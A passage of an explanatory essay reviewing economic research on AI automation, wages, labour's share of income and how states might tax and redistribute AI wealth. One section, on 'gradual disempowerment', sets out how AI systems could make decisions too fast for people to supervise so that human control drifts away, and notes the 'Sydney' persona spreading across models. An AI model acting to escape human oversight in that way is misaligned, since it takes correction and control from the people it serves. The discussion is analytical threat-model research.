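Korinek and Suh doubt that new kinds of work will protect wages in the long run, because they see new jobs as new combinations of old mental steps. Writing instructions for a chatbot, for example, involves defining a goal, reading an answer and deciding whether to try again, all of which people did long before chatbots. An AI that could do each step could do the new job as soon as the job existed. This argument is strong if AI can do every step, but has little force until then.

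People disagree about which tasks would be automated last. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) suggests physical work, because machines struggle with things people find effortless, such as walking over rough ground. But the paper acknowledges that if physical work is very hard but not impossible to automate, growing computing power will eventually automate it too, so plumbers would keep their work longer but not permanently.

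Restrepo describes an economy in which machines do every task that growth depends on. Total wages are at least as high as before AI, but labour's share of income approaches zero as computing power grows. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues instead that people will still have to check the machines' work, and that an economy full of unchecked AI output would look richer than it is. That seems right for the coming years but is less convincing for the long run, since it assumes that AI never becomes good at checking.

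### Would people pay for a human?

Thompson thinks customers would still want a person even if machines could do everything. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture, and now about 1% do. Nobody had imagined the jobs that replaced farm work, including his own as a podcaster.

Trammell took this seriously enough to write a second essay, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He imagines someone whose satisfaction is

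u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is now the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services, such as live concerts. This person could live well without any human services and values the first machine-made good ten times as highly as the first concert. But enthusiasm for more machine-made goods fades quickly. If L stays at 1, human services take 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. A mild taste for human company could thus keep the labour share high even in a world of perfect robots.

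Trammell nevertheless expects the share to fall, for several reasons:

- **Other things are scarce too.** Land and natural beaches won't multiply either, and rivals in war or in court may spend without limit to outdo each other.
- **Human services take time.** Most people wouldn't watch a mediocre film for free if something better were on.
- **Inventors keep producing new goods.** Coca-Cola Original had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today, although its flavour is still its own, because other firms kept launching new drinks.

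The last reason seems the strongest. Trammell points out that an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would tire of horses and yurts and spend nearly everything on songs. Instead, people invented cars and telephones. The arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American output today, and wages in those industries make up less than 0.6%. He also notes that labour's share of income could be high but go to a few star performers, which would not help anyone else.

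### The "permanent underclass"

In April 2026 Jasmine Sun described a cruder version of this argument in the *New York Times*, as a fear common in San Francisco. According to the passage reprinted in New Savanna's *The coming AI-driven workplace apocalypse [We aren't ready]* (2026), people in the AI industry think "the median person is screwed" and that only a few years are left to get rich. After that, they expect AI and robots to do all the work and everyone to stay in their current class, with the rich commanding the machines and the rest living on welfare.

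Sun adds that most economists and AI experts do not expect a permanent underclass, though she thinks society should prepare for one. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* agrees that no such class is coming.

Trammell and Patel's work gives some support to the fear that people's economic positions would freeze, because nobody could earn a fortune by working once machines did all the work. It doesn't follow that people who own little would be poor, since wages could be high and the state could tax the owners. And if automating physical work took decades, as the argument about rough ground implies, there would be no sudden deadline for getting rich.

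People would still enter such a period owning very different amounts of stock. Fortune (2026) reports that the poorest 40% of American earners hold $1.7 trillion in shares, about one year of their wages, while the top 20% hold $49.8 trillion, about six years of theirs. If share prices rose by 10%, the poorest 40% would gain the equivalent of about 9% of a year's wages and the top 20% about 60%.

### What American data show

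The share of American gross domestic income paid as wages and benefits fell from 58% in 1980 to 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, according to figures from the columnist Greg Ip reprinted in Briefly's *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers*. Most of that fall came before generative AI. Bank of America analysts link the recent part to productivity gains that have gone into profits, according to another Fortune (2026) article, but they don't show that AI caused those gains.

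The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford. They used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% after November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. It grew by about 10% in the other three groups. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below the level it would have reached if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. It arose mostly because firms hired fewer beginners rather than laying workers off, and older workers in the same occupations show no comparable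 gap. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Critics have proposed several other causes:

- **Interest rates.** Economists at Google blamed the rise in rates in 2022, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Stanford team compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, where the gap is 18 percentage points, and allowing for sensitivity to interest rates left it unchanged.
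- **Remote work.** Lambert and Schindler found that AI exposure explains much less once they take working from home into account. Their idea is plausible, since beginners learn partly by sitting beside colleagues. In the payroll data the same adjustment only cuts the 18 points to 15, and the gap also appears in jobs that nobody can do from home.
- **Education.** Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so a separate blow to graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, would look the same. Adjusting for this halves the gap to 9 points.

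The dispute over remote work may stem from differences in data, because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, while the Stanford team used payroll records. When the Stanford team applied a method similar to Lambert and Schindler's to the payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in juniors' share of new hires. Firms that took up remote work were also more likely to adopt generative AI later, so the two causes may be hard to separate.

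The education result is the most serious problem. The team replies that AI may hurt graduates because it is good at what schools teach, so the adjustment would remove part of the real effect. Both readings fit the data. The size of the gap outside ADP's clients is also uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. But in professional, information and financial services, the gaps in the two sources were similar, at 23 and 21 points.

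Pay has changed less than hiring. The Stanford team found that base pay differed little with a job's exposure to AI, although people who stayed in exposed jobs got somewhat smaller raises. Research by the investment firm Apollo, also described in Fortune, concludes that AI is reducing raises rather than jobs. The Stanford records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid office work, so they could miss part of the change.

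All of this is far from the collapse in wages that writers on AI fear. Total employment in the payroll sample rose by 6% after November 2022, and by 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, the losses in exposed jobs come to about 6% of the group's employment. The group is less than a tenth of the sample, so these losses are less than 0.6% of all jobs in it. If the labour share kept falling at its average pace since 1980, it would take about 260 years to reach the 13% in the first table.

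But steady wages and employment would not rule out a later collapse. In the task example, wages peak when machines can do 70% of the work and are a quarter lower at 80%. The labour share is an earlier warning sign, since it has already fallen from 90% to 62% by the time wages peak.

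## When states share wealth, and whether AI changes that

If AI shifts a lot of income to capital, the living standards of people who own little will depend on whether states tax the owners and pass the money on. The tax needed looks manageable. In the invented country where AI cut wages, a tax of 40 on the owners' 180 would restore workers' old income of 60. Korinek also thinks a small share of the extra output could compensate everyone whose work loses value, but he warns that politics may prevent this, and there is some historical support for his warning.

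### War, revolution, collapse and plague

The Stanford historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that most of the reduction in inequality in recorded history came from four kinds of violent shock: mass war, revolution, state collapse and plague. In peaceful times, inequality usually rose or stayed high.

The shocks reduced inequality in different ways. In Japan the richest 1% received about 20% of all income in 1938 and about 6% in 1945, after wartime taxes, price controls and bombing had wiped out many fortunes. Revolutionaries in Russia and China seized land and factories and killed many of the owners. When the western Roman Empire fell, the rich lost the offices and estates that had made them rich, so the gap narrowed while most people became poorer. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's population, which made workers scarce, and the real wages of English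 labourers roughly doubled over the following century.

Plagues have reduced inequality by killing workers, which made labor scarce and raised wages. Advanced AI would have the opposite effect because it adds workers. The other events that have reduced inequality are war, revolution and state collapse, which nobody would choose as a way of sharing income.

Scheidel's critics point to levelling without catastrophe. Inequality fell in much of Latin America in the 2000s, as more people finished school and governments paid cash to poor families. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still became one of the most equal countries in the world. Scheidel considers the Latin American decline small and possibly temporary, and he argues that the wars put pressure on neutral countries too. His argument about neutral countries makes his claim hard to test, because almost any levelling in the twentieth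 century happened near a world war. His evidence gives stronger support to the claim that large, fast levelling has usually been violent than to the claim that peaceful levelling is impossible.

In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), which follows twenty countries over two centuries, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue that voters support high taxes on the rich when the state has visibly favoured the rich. They say this happens in mass wars, when the government conscripts young men while factory owners profit from its orders. In Britain during the First World War, campaigners demanded a "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of men. Countries that mobilised large armies raised their top income tax rates much further than countries that stayed out, and the American top rate went from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918. Giving more people the vote had little effect on top rates by itself.

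The 77% rate applied only to incomes above $1 million, so most rich people paid a lower rate. The Russian Revolution took place during the war, and governments may have raised taxes because it frightened them. The United States also raised its top rate from 25% in 1931 to 63% in 1932 and 79% in 1936, during a deep depression in peacetime. Mass war may therefore be a common cause of high taxes on the rich but not a necessary one.

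AI would not be the first technology to weaken this cause. Scheve and Stasavage link the rise of the mass army to railways, which could carry and supply millions of soldiers, and its decline to guided weapons, which made smaller professional forces more effective. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and its top tax rate fell from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988, though many other things changed in those years. Drones could continue the trend, but both armies in Ukraine use them in huge numbers and still need hundreds of thousands of soldiers.

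### What a revolt is worth

Another explanation is fear of revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that European elites shared income and power in the nineteenth century mainly to prevent revolts.

In a simplified version of their model, an elite holds a share T of national income and everyone else holds 1 − T. A revolt would give the whole economy to the rebels but destroy a share M of it, leaving them 1 − M. Revolting therefore benefits them when T is greater than M, and the elite can prevent it by giving up the difference, T − M.

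| Elite's share (T) | Share that revolt destroys (M) | Others' income without transfers | Others' income after revolt | Least the elite must give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

AI could raise M from 0.3 to 0.8 in two ways. Automated police would make a revolt more costly to fight, and rebels who captured an automated factory might find that its owners had switched off the software. The elite could then hold 70% of income and concede nothing. But AI would also raise T, and in the last row the elite has to pay again because workers have so little. In the country whose income doubled to 200, workers in that row receive a total of 40, less than the 60 they earned before AI.

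The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) set out a related argument when it gave Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson the economics prize. In it, an elite that has no reason to fear a revolt taxes everyone else as heavily as it can. People respond by working informally, where the elite can tax them less, and national income falls. An elite whose machines do most of the production would lose little from this.

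Transfers may fail to prevent a revolt even when the elite is afraid, because the elite cannot commit to continuing them. This is known as the commitment problem. People can threaten a revolt only in some years, for example when they are well organised or the government is weak, and in other years the elite has no reason to pay. Suppose that income is 1 a year, ordinary people receive half of it, and next year's income is worth 0.9 of this year's. A revolt would give ordinary people 0.7 a year permanently, worth 7 in total. The elite can raise their income to at most 0.9 in a dangerous year, and leaves it at 0.5 in a quiet one. If each later year is dangerous with probability q, the most that people in a dangerous year can expect from transfers is 5.4 + 3.6q, which reaches 7 only if q is at least 0.44.

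Acemoglu and Robinson argue that if threats of revolution are rare, people will not trust the elite to keep transferring wealth to them, so the elite has to give them the vote, which lets them set taxes every year. If threats are frequent, the elite can keep power and continue the transfers. They think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became democratic. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a paper on how capitalism survives its crises, notes that Bismarck introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the party whose supporters he was trying to win over. The paper also cites research by Aidt and Jensen, who found that extensions of the vote in Europe between 1820 and 1938 tended to follow signs of revolutionary threat.

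Britain partly fits the model. Parliament widened the franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884. The Gini coefficient for incomes in England and Wales rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901. Taxes grew from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. But Acemoglu and Robinson attribute part of the fall in inequality to the growing number of skilled workers, and the 1927 tax figure also reflects the First World War. Their model cannot explain the 1832 reform, because it gave the vote mostly to the middle class and left the poor still without a majority.

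The model implies that if AI automation gradually removes the threat of revolt, people need to obtain lasting rights to income while the threat still exists, because an elite that no longer fears revolt has no reason to grant new ones.

### Soldiers, strikers and voters

Strikes are a milder threat than revolt, and they work only if the employer needs the striker. A strike by staff whose work AI can do would do a company little harm, although electricians and others who keep the data centres running would have more leverage than before. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) suggests that writers, researchers and other people whose work trains AI could instead form organisations that bargain over how that work is used, and withhold new material if companies refuse their terms. This might work for fresh news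 or scientific data, but companies already have most older material, so the bargaining power would belong to people who produce something AI companies still need.

Owners might also have their own reasons to share. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) considers whether automation could hurt owners by destroying the middle class that buys mass-produced goods. Cars and phones are cheap because companies spread design costs over millions of buyers. But each company would prefer other companies to pay for its customers' incomes, so this motive gives owners more reason to support a tax on all companies than to share voluntarily.

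Fear may lead owners to choose repression instead, which is the usual result in *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026). In the paper's model, the government's chance of surviving a revolt depends on the labour share of income divided by the capital share. If rebels' expected gain has an invented value of 2, that chance is 75% when workers receive 60% of income and 21% when they receive 30%. Each company ignores this risk because its own machines barely change the national shares, so companies automate more than owners as a group would like.

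A government that serves the owners can respond by providing public goods that people would lose in a revolt, or by repressing protest. Repression costs a roughly fixed share of output, because it always needs an army and police, while redistribution becomes more expensive as automation advances. The government therefore eventually chooses repression, unless the threat of revolt is weak or repression is very expensive. The result still holds when companies can also invent new tasks for workers. This weakens the hope in Acemoglu's *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To* (2026) that steering technology towards "pro-worker AI" could prevent the harm, though new tasks do make a revolt less likely in the model.

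Past governments have responded with both repression and compensation. The Mexican state repressed miners who protested against losing work to machines, while the American authorities answered the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 with compensation. Some rulers avoided the choice by blocking the machines. The Roman emperor Vespasian rewarded an engineer who could move heavy columns cheaply, but refused to use his method so that the poor would keep their work.

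In a democracy, according to the same model, owners come to prefer a coup once they have enough capital and voters can tax them at a rate above

1 − (1 − χ)(1 − R)

where R is the share of output that repression costs and χ is the chance that a revolt succeeds anyway. If R is 10% and χ is 5%, the threshold is 14.5%. If they are 30% and 20%, it is 44%. Many rich democracies have taxed profits at well over 14.5% for decades without a coup, so owners must expect overthrowing a democracy to be much more expensive or risky than in the first case. The model also leaves out judges, officials and officers who would resist. Automated forces that obeyed any order would lower both numbers, which makes control over such forces important for anyone who relies on the ballot.

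Optimists expect voters to act long before the rich could escape redistribution. The blogger betterthanrandom (2026), in *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, thinks the rich could escape it only if an army of killer robots appeared overnight, and that otherwise governments will introduce it along the way. There is good evidence that democracies respond quickly to widespread hardship. During the pandemic, the American government sent money to most households within weeks, and the poverty rate that counts such transfers fell to a record low of 7.8% in 2021. It rose to 12.4% a year later, after most of the programmes had ended. Congress had also borrowed much of the money instead of taxing the rich.

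Evidence across countries is also mixed. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* reports that democracy raises tax revenue as a share of national income but has no robust effect on inequality. The paper's explanations include political capture by the rich, policies that favour the middle class, and new opportunities that some people use much better than others. Mass automation might weaken the middle-class explanation, because office workers would also lose out and would share the poor's interest in taxing capital. Capture could get worse, because the owners of capital would have far more money to spend on politics.

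### Does mass job loss lead to unrest?

The revolt model assumes that people who lose income fight back. Some of the closest evidence comes from England in 1830, when farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots. Caprettini and Voth found more unrest in places that had adopted the machines, though the effect was smaller where labourers could find other work. The government hanged 19 rioters and transported hundreds to Australia. But Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck's *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015) found that the riots also made nearby voters more likely to elect supporters of reform the following year. Most of these voters were men of property, so fear of disorder did influence people with power, although the labourers did not get the vote for decades.

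Studies of Brazil since the 1990s have likewise linked labour-saving farming to unrest over land, to which the state responded with both repression and redistribution. According to a review of recent research that Acemoglu and colleagues quote, people in rich countries who lose from new technology tend to turn against the political status quo. Most do so by voting, often for radical-right parties, which do not always propose to tax capital.

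Unemployment can also make people passive. In a study published in 1933, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel described Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time, yet they borrowed fewer library books and took less part in politics. Resignation was much more common than anger. The study covers only one village, but its findings are a serious problem for the revolt model, in which poorer people are more willing to fight.

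Cuts in public support also seem to make unrest more likely. In *Austerity and Anarchy* (2020), Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth found that riots, demonstrations and political killings in European countries from 1919 to 2008 became more frequent when governments cut spending. Tax rises had much less effect. A state that kept paying benefits through a wave of job losses could therefore remain calm, while one that lost its income tax revenue and cut pensions could face unrest from people who had never worked with AI.

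None of these studies covers a country where most people have lost their wages for good. The Great Depression came closest, with about a quarter of workers unemployed in the United States and even more in Germany. American voters elected a government that raised taxes on the rich and created public pensions, while German democracy collapsed. Severe economic hardship caused political change in both countries, but it did not determine whether the change would protect the people who were suffering.

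### What states could tax and pay out

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone without conditions. States choose separately whom to tax and whom to pay, so a basic income reduces inequality only if owners of capital provide most of the money. Paying 265 million American adults $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of what the country produces. If output doubled, the same payments would take a twentieth. Trials have found that a basic income improves wellbeing and has limited effects on how much people work, but no country has adopted a universal one permanently.

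In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare ways to fund redistribution. They separate AI software from the physical capital it runs on, including chips and robots. Once AI can do every essential task, its owners can copy the software onto any available machine, so the supply of machines limits output. A growing share of income then goes to the owners of machines, and the share paid for software shrinks towards zero.

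A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, would therefore work for a while, then raise less as software's share of national income fell. If software earned 20% of national income, a 30% tax on it would raise 6% of national income. If its share fell to 2%, the tax would raise only 0.6%. This conclusion assumes that AI companies compete, or at least that prices roughly follow what software adds to output. A company with a lasting monopoly could keep its software scarce and expensive, and a tax on its profits would continue to raise money. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) assumes a monopoly producer, and in its model the productivity of AI determines both how much workers lose and the tax base available to compensate them.

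| Remedy | Main cost | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital, including chips and robots | Less investment, which hurts workers while production still needs them | Owners move capital abroad or hide its value |
| Token tax | Dearer AI, including for people who use it in their work | The share of income that software earns shrinks |
| Tradable permits to build chips and robots | Slower growth and close inspection of factories | Countries that refuse to join |
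| Land tax | Little, since nobody can move land or make less of it | Natural resources earn under 5% of income |
| Consumption tax | Takes a larger share of poor people's income | AI systems use output for purposes other than human consumption |
| Public wealth fund or personal shares | Existing shareholders lose part of their holdings | Citizens sell their shares, or politicians spend the fund |

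The best tax changes over time. Growiec and colleagues cite work by Korinek and Lockwood, who favour consumption taxes during the transition because these discourage investment less than capital taxes do. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly suggest a value-added tax on AI services, with rebates. The rebates matter because poor people spend a larger share of their income. If a rich person spends 100 and a poor person 20, a 10% tax raises 12, and paying each of them 6 leaves the poor person 4 better off and the rich person 4 worse off. Capital taxes become more suitable once production no longer depends on workers.

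The main weakness of a capital tax is that capital can move. A government can tax a data centre within its borders, but the company may build the next one elsewhere. The problem is worse for countries behind the technological frontier, where foreigners may own most of the AI and machines and take the income abroad. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal that would set each company's contribution by its sales in a country instead of its location, so moving its headquarters would not reduce what it owes.

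Under universal basic capital, each citizen owns a stake in companies and receives the income from it. Suppose workers in the example have 20 in wages and a public payment of 40, and total income then doubles again to 400 while wages stay the same. If the payment also stays the same, workers have 60, or 15% of total income. If they instead own 22% of all capital, which also paid them 40 at the start, their capital income rises to 84 and they have 104. A government could raise the payment in line with capital income, but owners of capital would have a reason to lobby against every increase.

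Ownership therefore solves only part of the commitment problem that Acemoglu and Robinson describe. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Ownership can also become concentrated if people can sell their shares. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in the early 1990s, but many sold theirs cheaply, and a small group gained control of the most valuable companies. Growiec and colleagues conclude that citizens should not be able to sell or accumulate their stakes.

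### The proposals of 2026

In September 2026, Kaushik Basu, an economist at Cornell University and a former chief economic adviser to the Indian government, made a political case in the Indian newspaper Mint for a special tax on the wealth of the super-rich. He thinks a handful of super-rich people using AI to end democracy is a more realistic danger than AI turning on its creators. The proceeds would go to people below a certain income. The tax would apply to fortunes however they were made, not to AI itself.

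Whether Basu's tax would do what he wants depends on its rate, which he does not give. A fortune that grows by 10% a year and is taxed at 3% a year still nearly doubles in ten years. Such a tax could pay for a lot of support for the poor while barely reducing the owner's power. A tax high enough to shrink fortunes would give their owners a much stronger reason to leave or to fight the tax. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, also call for a wealth tax, along with a basic income, if AI causes mass unemployment. Part of their reasoning is purely economic, since people without wages could not buy what AI produces.

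Some of the people who would pay higher taxes support them. In his January essay, Amodei backed progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies, and said that Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He warned other billionaires that if they did not support a well-designed tax, they would get a bad one designed by a mob. This is close to the bargain in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, offered by a member of the elite, but it would persuade the others only as long as they believed a mob could impose such a tax.

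*The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposed that AI companies commit in advance to sharing any extreme profits. Companies may agree more easily while such profits are unlikely, because they give up little by signing. But the clause would matter most once a company was extremely rich and could afford to fight the contract in court for years or lobby governments to change the law. Like the vote, the clause protects people only if institutions can still enforce it.

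Governments have so far moved cautiously. According to ZNetwork's *AI Populism Could Redeem the AI Transition*, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an executive order in May 2026 telling the state to explore severance standards, worker ownership and universal basic capital, though the order itself makes no payments. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed an AI tax and a requirement that businesses give workers a stake. ZNetwork also mentions reports that Donald Trump, his former adviser Steve Bannon and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, are interested in such ideas.

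Altman outlined a fund of this kind in 2021. Large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year, and landowners would pay a similar tax in cash. If the levy took 2.5% of the shares still in private hands each year, the public would own 7% after three years and 22% after ten. In the example, workers needed 22% to recover their old income, so a government that expected AI to replace most work within three years would also have to tax capital until the fund had grown enough.

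## How people could lose political influence without a coup

A public fund or a basic income helps people only while the government chooses to keep paying them. Several writers think governments look after citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, just as companies need workers and customers. If advanced AI removed that need, people could lose their political influence without a coup or a cancelled election.

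### What a worker is worth to the treasury

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares income from AI with income from oil. Countries rich in oil or minerals often grow slowly and stay poor, which economists call the resource curse. One cause is that these resources bring in money whether or not the population is healthy and educated, so rulers earn nothing by building schools. Drago and Laine expect "labor-replacing AI" to put every government in this position. Governments would live on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use their systems, and competition with other states would push them to spend the money on data centres instead of people.

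The invented country where AI cut wages from 60 to 20 illustrates the change. Suppose its government taxes all income at 25%.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages | 15 | 5 |
| Tax from owners' income | 10 | 45 |
| Share of revenue that comes from work | 60% | 10% |
| Extra tax if better schools raise wages by 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

If the better schools cost 1 a year, the treasury makes a profit of 0.5 on them before AI and a loss of 0.5 afterwards, even though it is twice as rich. Drago and Laine use the same reasoning against people who say parents will always want human teachers. Parents may well want them, but the government will have lost its financial reason to pay for the schools. But the workers would still gain 2 in wages from schools that cost 1, so a government that cared about them or needed their votes would keep paying.

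Rich countries are a long way from the right-hand column. In the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue. Company taxes brought in 11.5% in 2022, according to Drago and Laine. The American federal government relies even more on taxing individuals, and in the 2024 fiscal year it raised about 49% of its revenue from individual income taxes and 35% from payroll taxes. Taxes on work account for somewhat less than the combined 84%, because income tax also falls on dividends, capital gains and business profits.

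Drago and Laine suggest watching government revenue for signs of the intelligence curse. They say it will be taking hold when rich countries' revenues look like those of Saudi Arabia (75% from oil), the Democratic Republic of the Congo (about a third from mining) or Norway (about 30% from oil). But Norway is one of the best-governed countries in the world, so such a share can't be much of a warning by itself.

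### What oil has done to governments

Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both were very poor when their long-serving autocrats took over in the 1970s. Oman built public services quickly, and its child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the president's small circle kept the money, most people stayed very poor, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Resource wealth therefore doesn't determine how a government treats its people.

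Eibl and Hertog think fear of revolt explains the difference. They expect oil-rich rulers to enrich a small group unless a credible threat of revolt makes it safer to share the wealth. Oman's sultan had faced such a threat during a long rebellion in Dhofar province. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from an autocrat whose AI could detect and crush an uprising.

Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those which were already fairly democratic avoided the damage. When Norway found oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Its oil fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. The countries most likely to earn large incomes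 from AI include several old democracies, which is a reason for some optimism about them. People in China have much less reason for optimism. And since Norway still gets most of its revenue from elsewhere, its example doesn't show whether a democracy holds up when its citizens' work is worth nothing to the state.

Political scientists also dispute whether resource wealth harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over two centuries and found that they did not become more autocratic as their resource income rose. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the link appears only after the 1970s, when governments took over the oil profits that foreign companies had kept. If they are right, oil harms democracy when the profits go to the government. AI profits go to companies first, so they would pose the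 same risk to the extent that governments taxed them heavily, which a large basic income would require.

AI could weaken people's political influence more than oil wealth does. Oil runs out, which gives governments such as Saudi Arabia's a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and its army. Advanced AI would keep improving and could do the work of officials and soldiers too.

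### Economy, culture and state

Officials and soldiers matter more in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), where Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people influence an economy, a culture or a state in two ways. People do so deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and also without trying, because none of these systems has ever been able to run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence people have without trying may matter more, and that it is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society without it.

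People spend their wages, so companies make things that people want. Consumer spending is about 70% of American output. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to hand AI more and more decisions about hiring, suppliers and investment, because a company that insisted on human approval would lose business to faster rivals. The change could begin before AI is good enough to replace anyone, as students avoid training for work they expect to disappear and employers stop training them. That would leave fewer skilled people to compete with AI.

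The argument about culture starts from the fact that beliefs, songs and customs spread from one person to another. A belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to disappear along with its believers, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and read most of what circulates could keep such a belief going without any human followers. The example given is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney became training data, and models from other companies now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage and spread mainly because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence for a culture that no longer needs people.

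The state depends on people as taxpayers and as staff who can refuse an order. Suppose a minister gives an unlawful instruction that ten officials must carry out, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten comply is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the instruction needs 50 officials, the chance falls to about 0.5%. If AI does most of the work and only two officials are needed, it rises to 81%. Real officials influence one another, so the true figures could be higher or lower. But a government that replaces its staff removes this obstacle, even if it only meant to save money. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI will draft and interpret laws so complex that citizens could no longer understand or challenge them without an AI's help.

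Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence over the economy, the state or culture can be used for or against people in the other two. Voters could use the state to keep the economy in check, or a strong culture could restrain both, but economic power could also be used to weaken voters' influence over the state.

| Where people lose influence | How this weakens them elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Economy | Companies have more money for lobbying and for buying media, and politicians court whoever brings in revenue |
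| Culture | Voters form their opinions from material that AI wrote and selected, and fewer customers or workers shun a harmful company |
| State | Governments write the rules on property and trade, and decide what schools teach and what people may publish |

Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence both laws and public attitudes. But doctors eventually changed public opinion, governments restricted advertising and raised taxes, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to under 12%. The links between economy, culture and state that had helped the companies also helped to reduce their influence, but this took more than half a century, and there may not be that much time with AI.

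The two accounts differ on who would end up in charge. Drago and Laine expect powerful people to do well, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think even the owners may lose control, because AI would make too many decisions, too quickly, for them to supervise. In their view, each system might follow its instructions while the combined result drifted away from what anybody wanted. If so, the rich have a selfish reason to help prevent it, which they would lack if AI reliably made them more powerful.

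### Myerson's networkers and caretakers

Both dangers could arise before AI can do everything, according to Roger Myerson, an economist at the University of Chicago who shared the 2007 Nobel prize. His September essay, *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Myerson, 2026), divides workers by whether they could work from home in the pandemic. "Networkers" could, because they received text, data and images through the internet, applied what they knew, and sent out new ones that helped to guide large organisations. "Caretakers" had to go out because they looked after people, places or things.

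Networkers were lucky in 2020, but Myerson thinks their jobs are now more exposed to AI. Everything they take in and produce is digital, so developers can use the record of their work to train a model to imitate it.

Myerson contrasts AI with the technologies of the nineteenth century. Motors replaced muscles, which affected caretakers, while electric communication carried information quickly over long distances and so made people who could process it more useful. During the twentieth century a growing part of humanity did this kind of work, and Myerson suggests that the large, literate middle class it created may have contributed to the unprecedented spread of democracy. AI could push people back towards local caretaking. It also cuts the cost of administration, so companies and government departments could grow larger while fewer people directed them.

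The claim about democracy is uncertain. Germany had a large educated middle class when it became a dictatorship in 1933, and China has one now without being a democracy. *From Education to Democracy?*, a 2005 paper by Acemoglu and three co-authors, found that countries where schooling grew faster than elsewhere did not become more democratic as a result. That finding counts against literacy as a cause, but Myerson's point is partly about jobs. A clerk who handles a company's accounts knows what the company is doing and could tell somebody, while an equally educated gardener could not. No study has tested whether democracies weaken when such jobs disappear.

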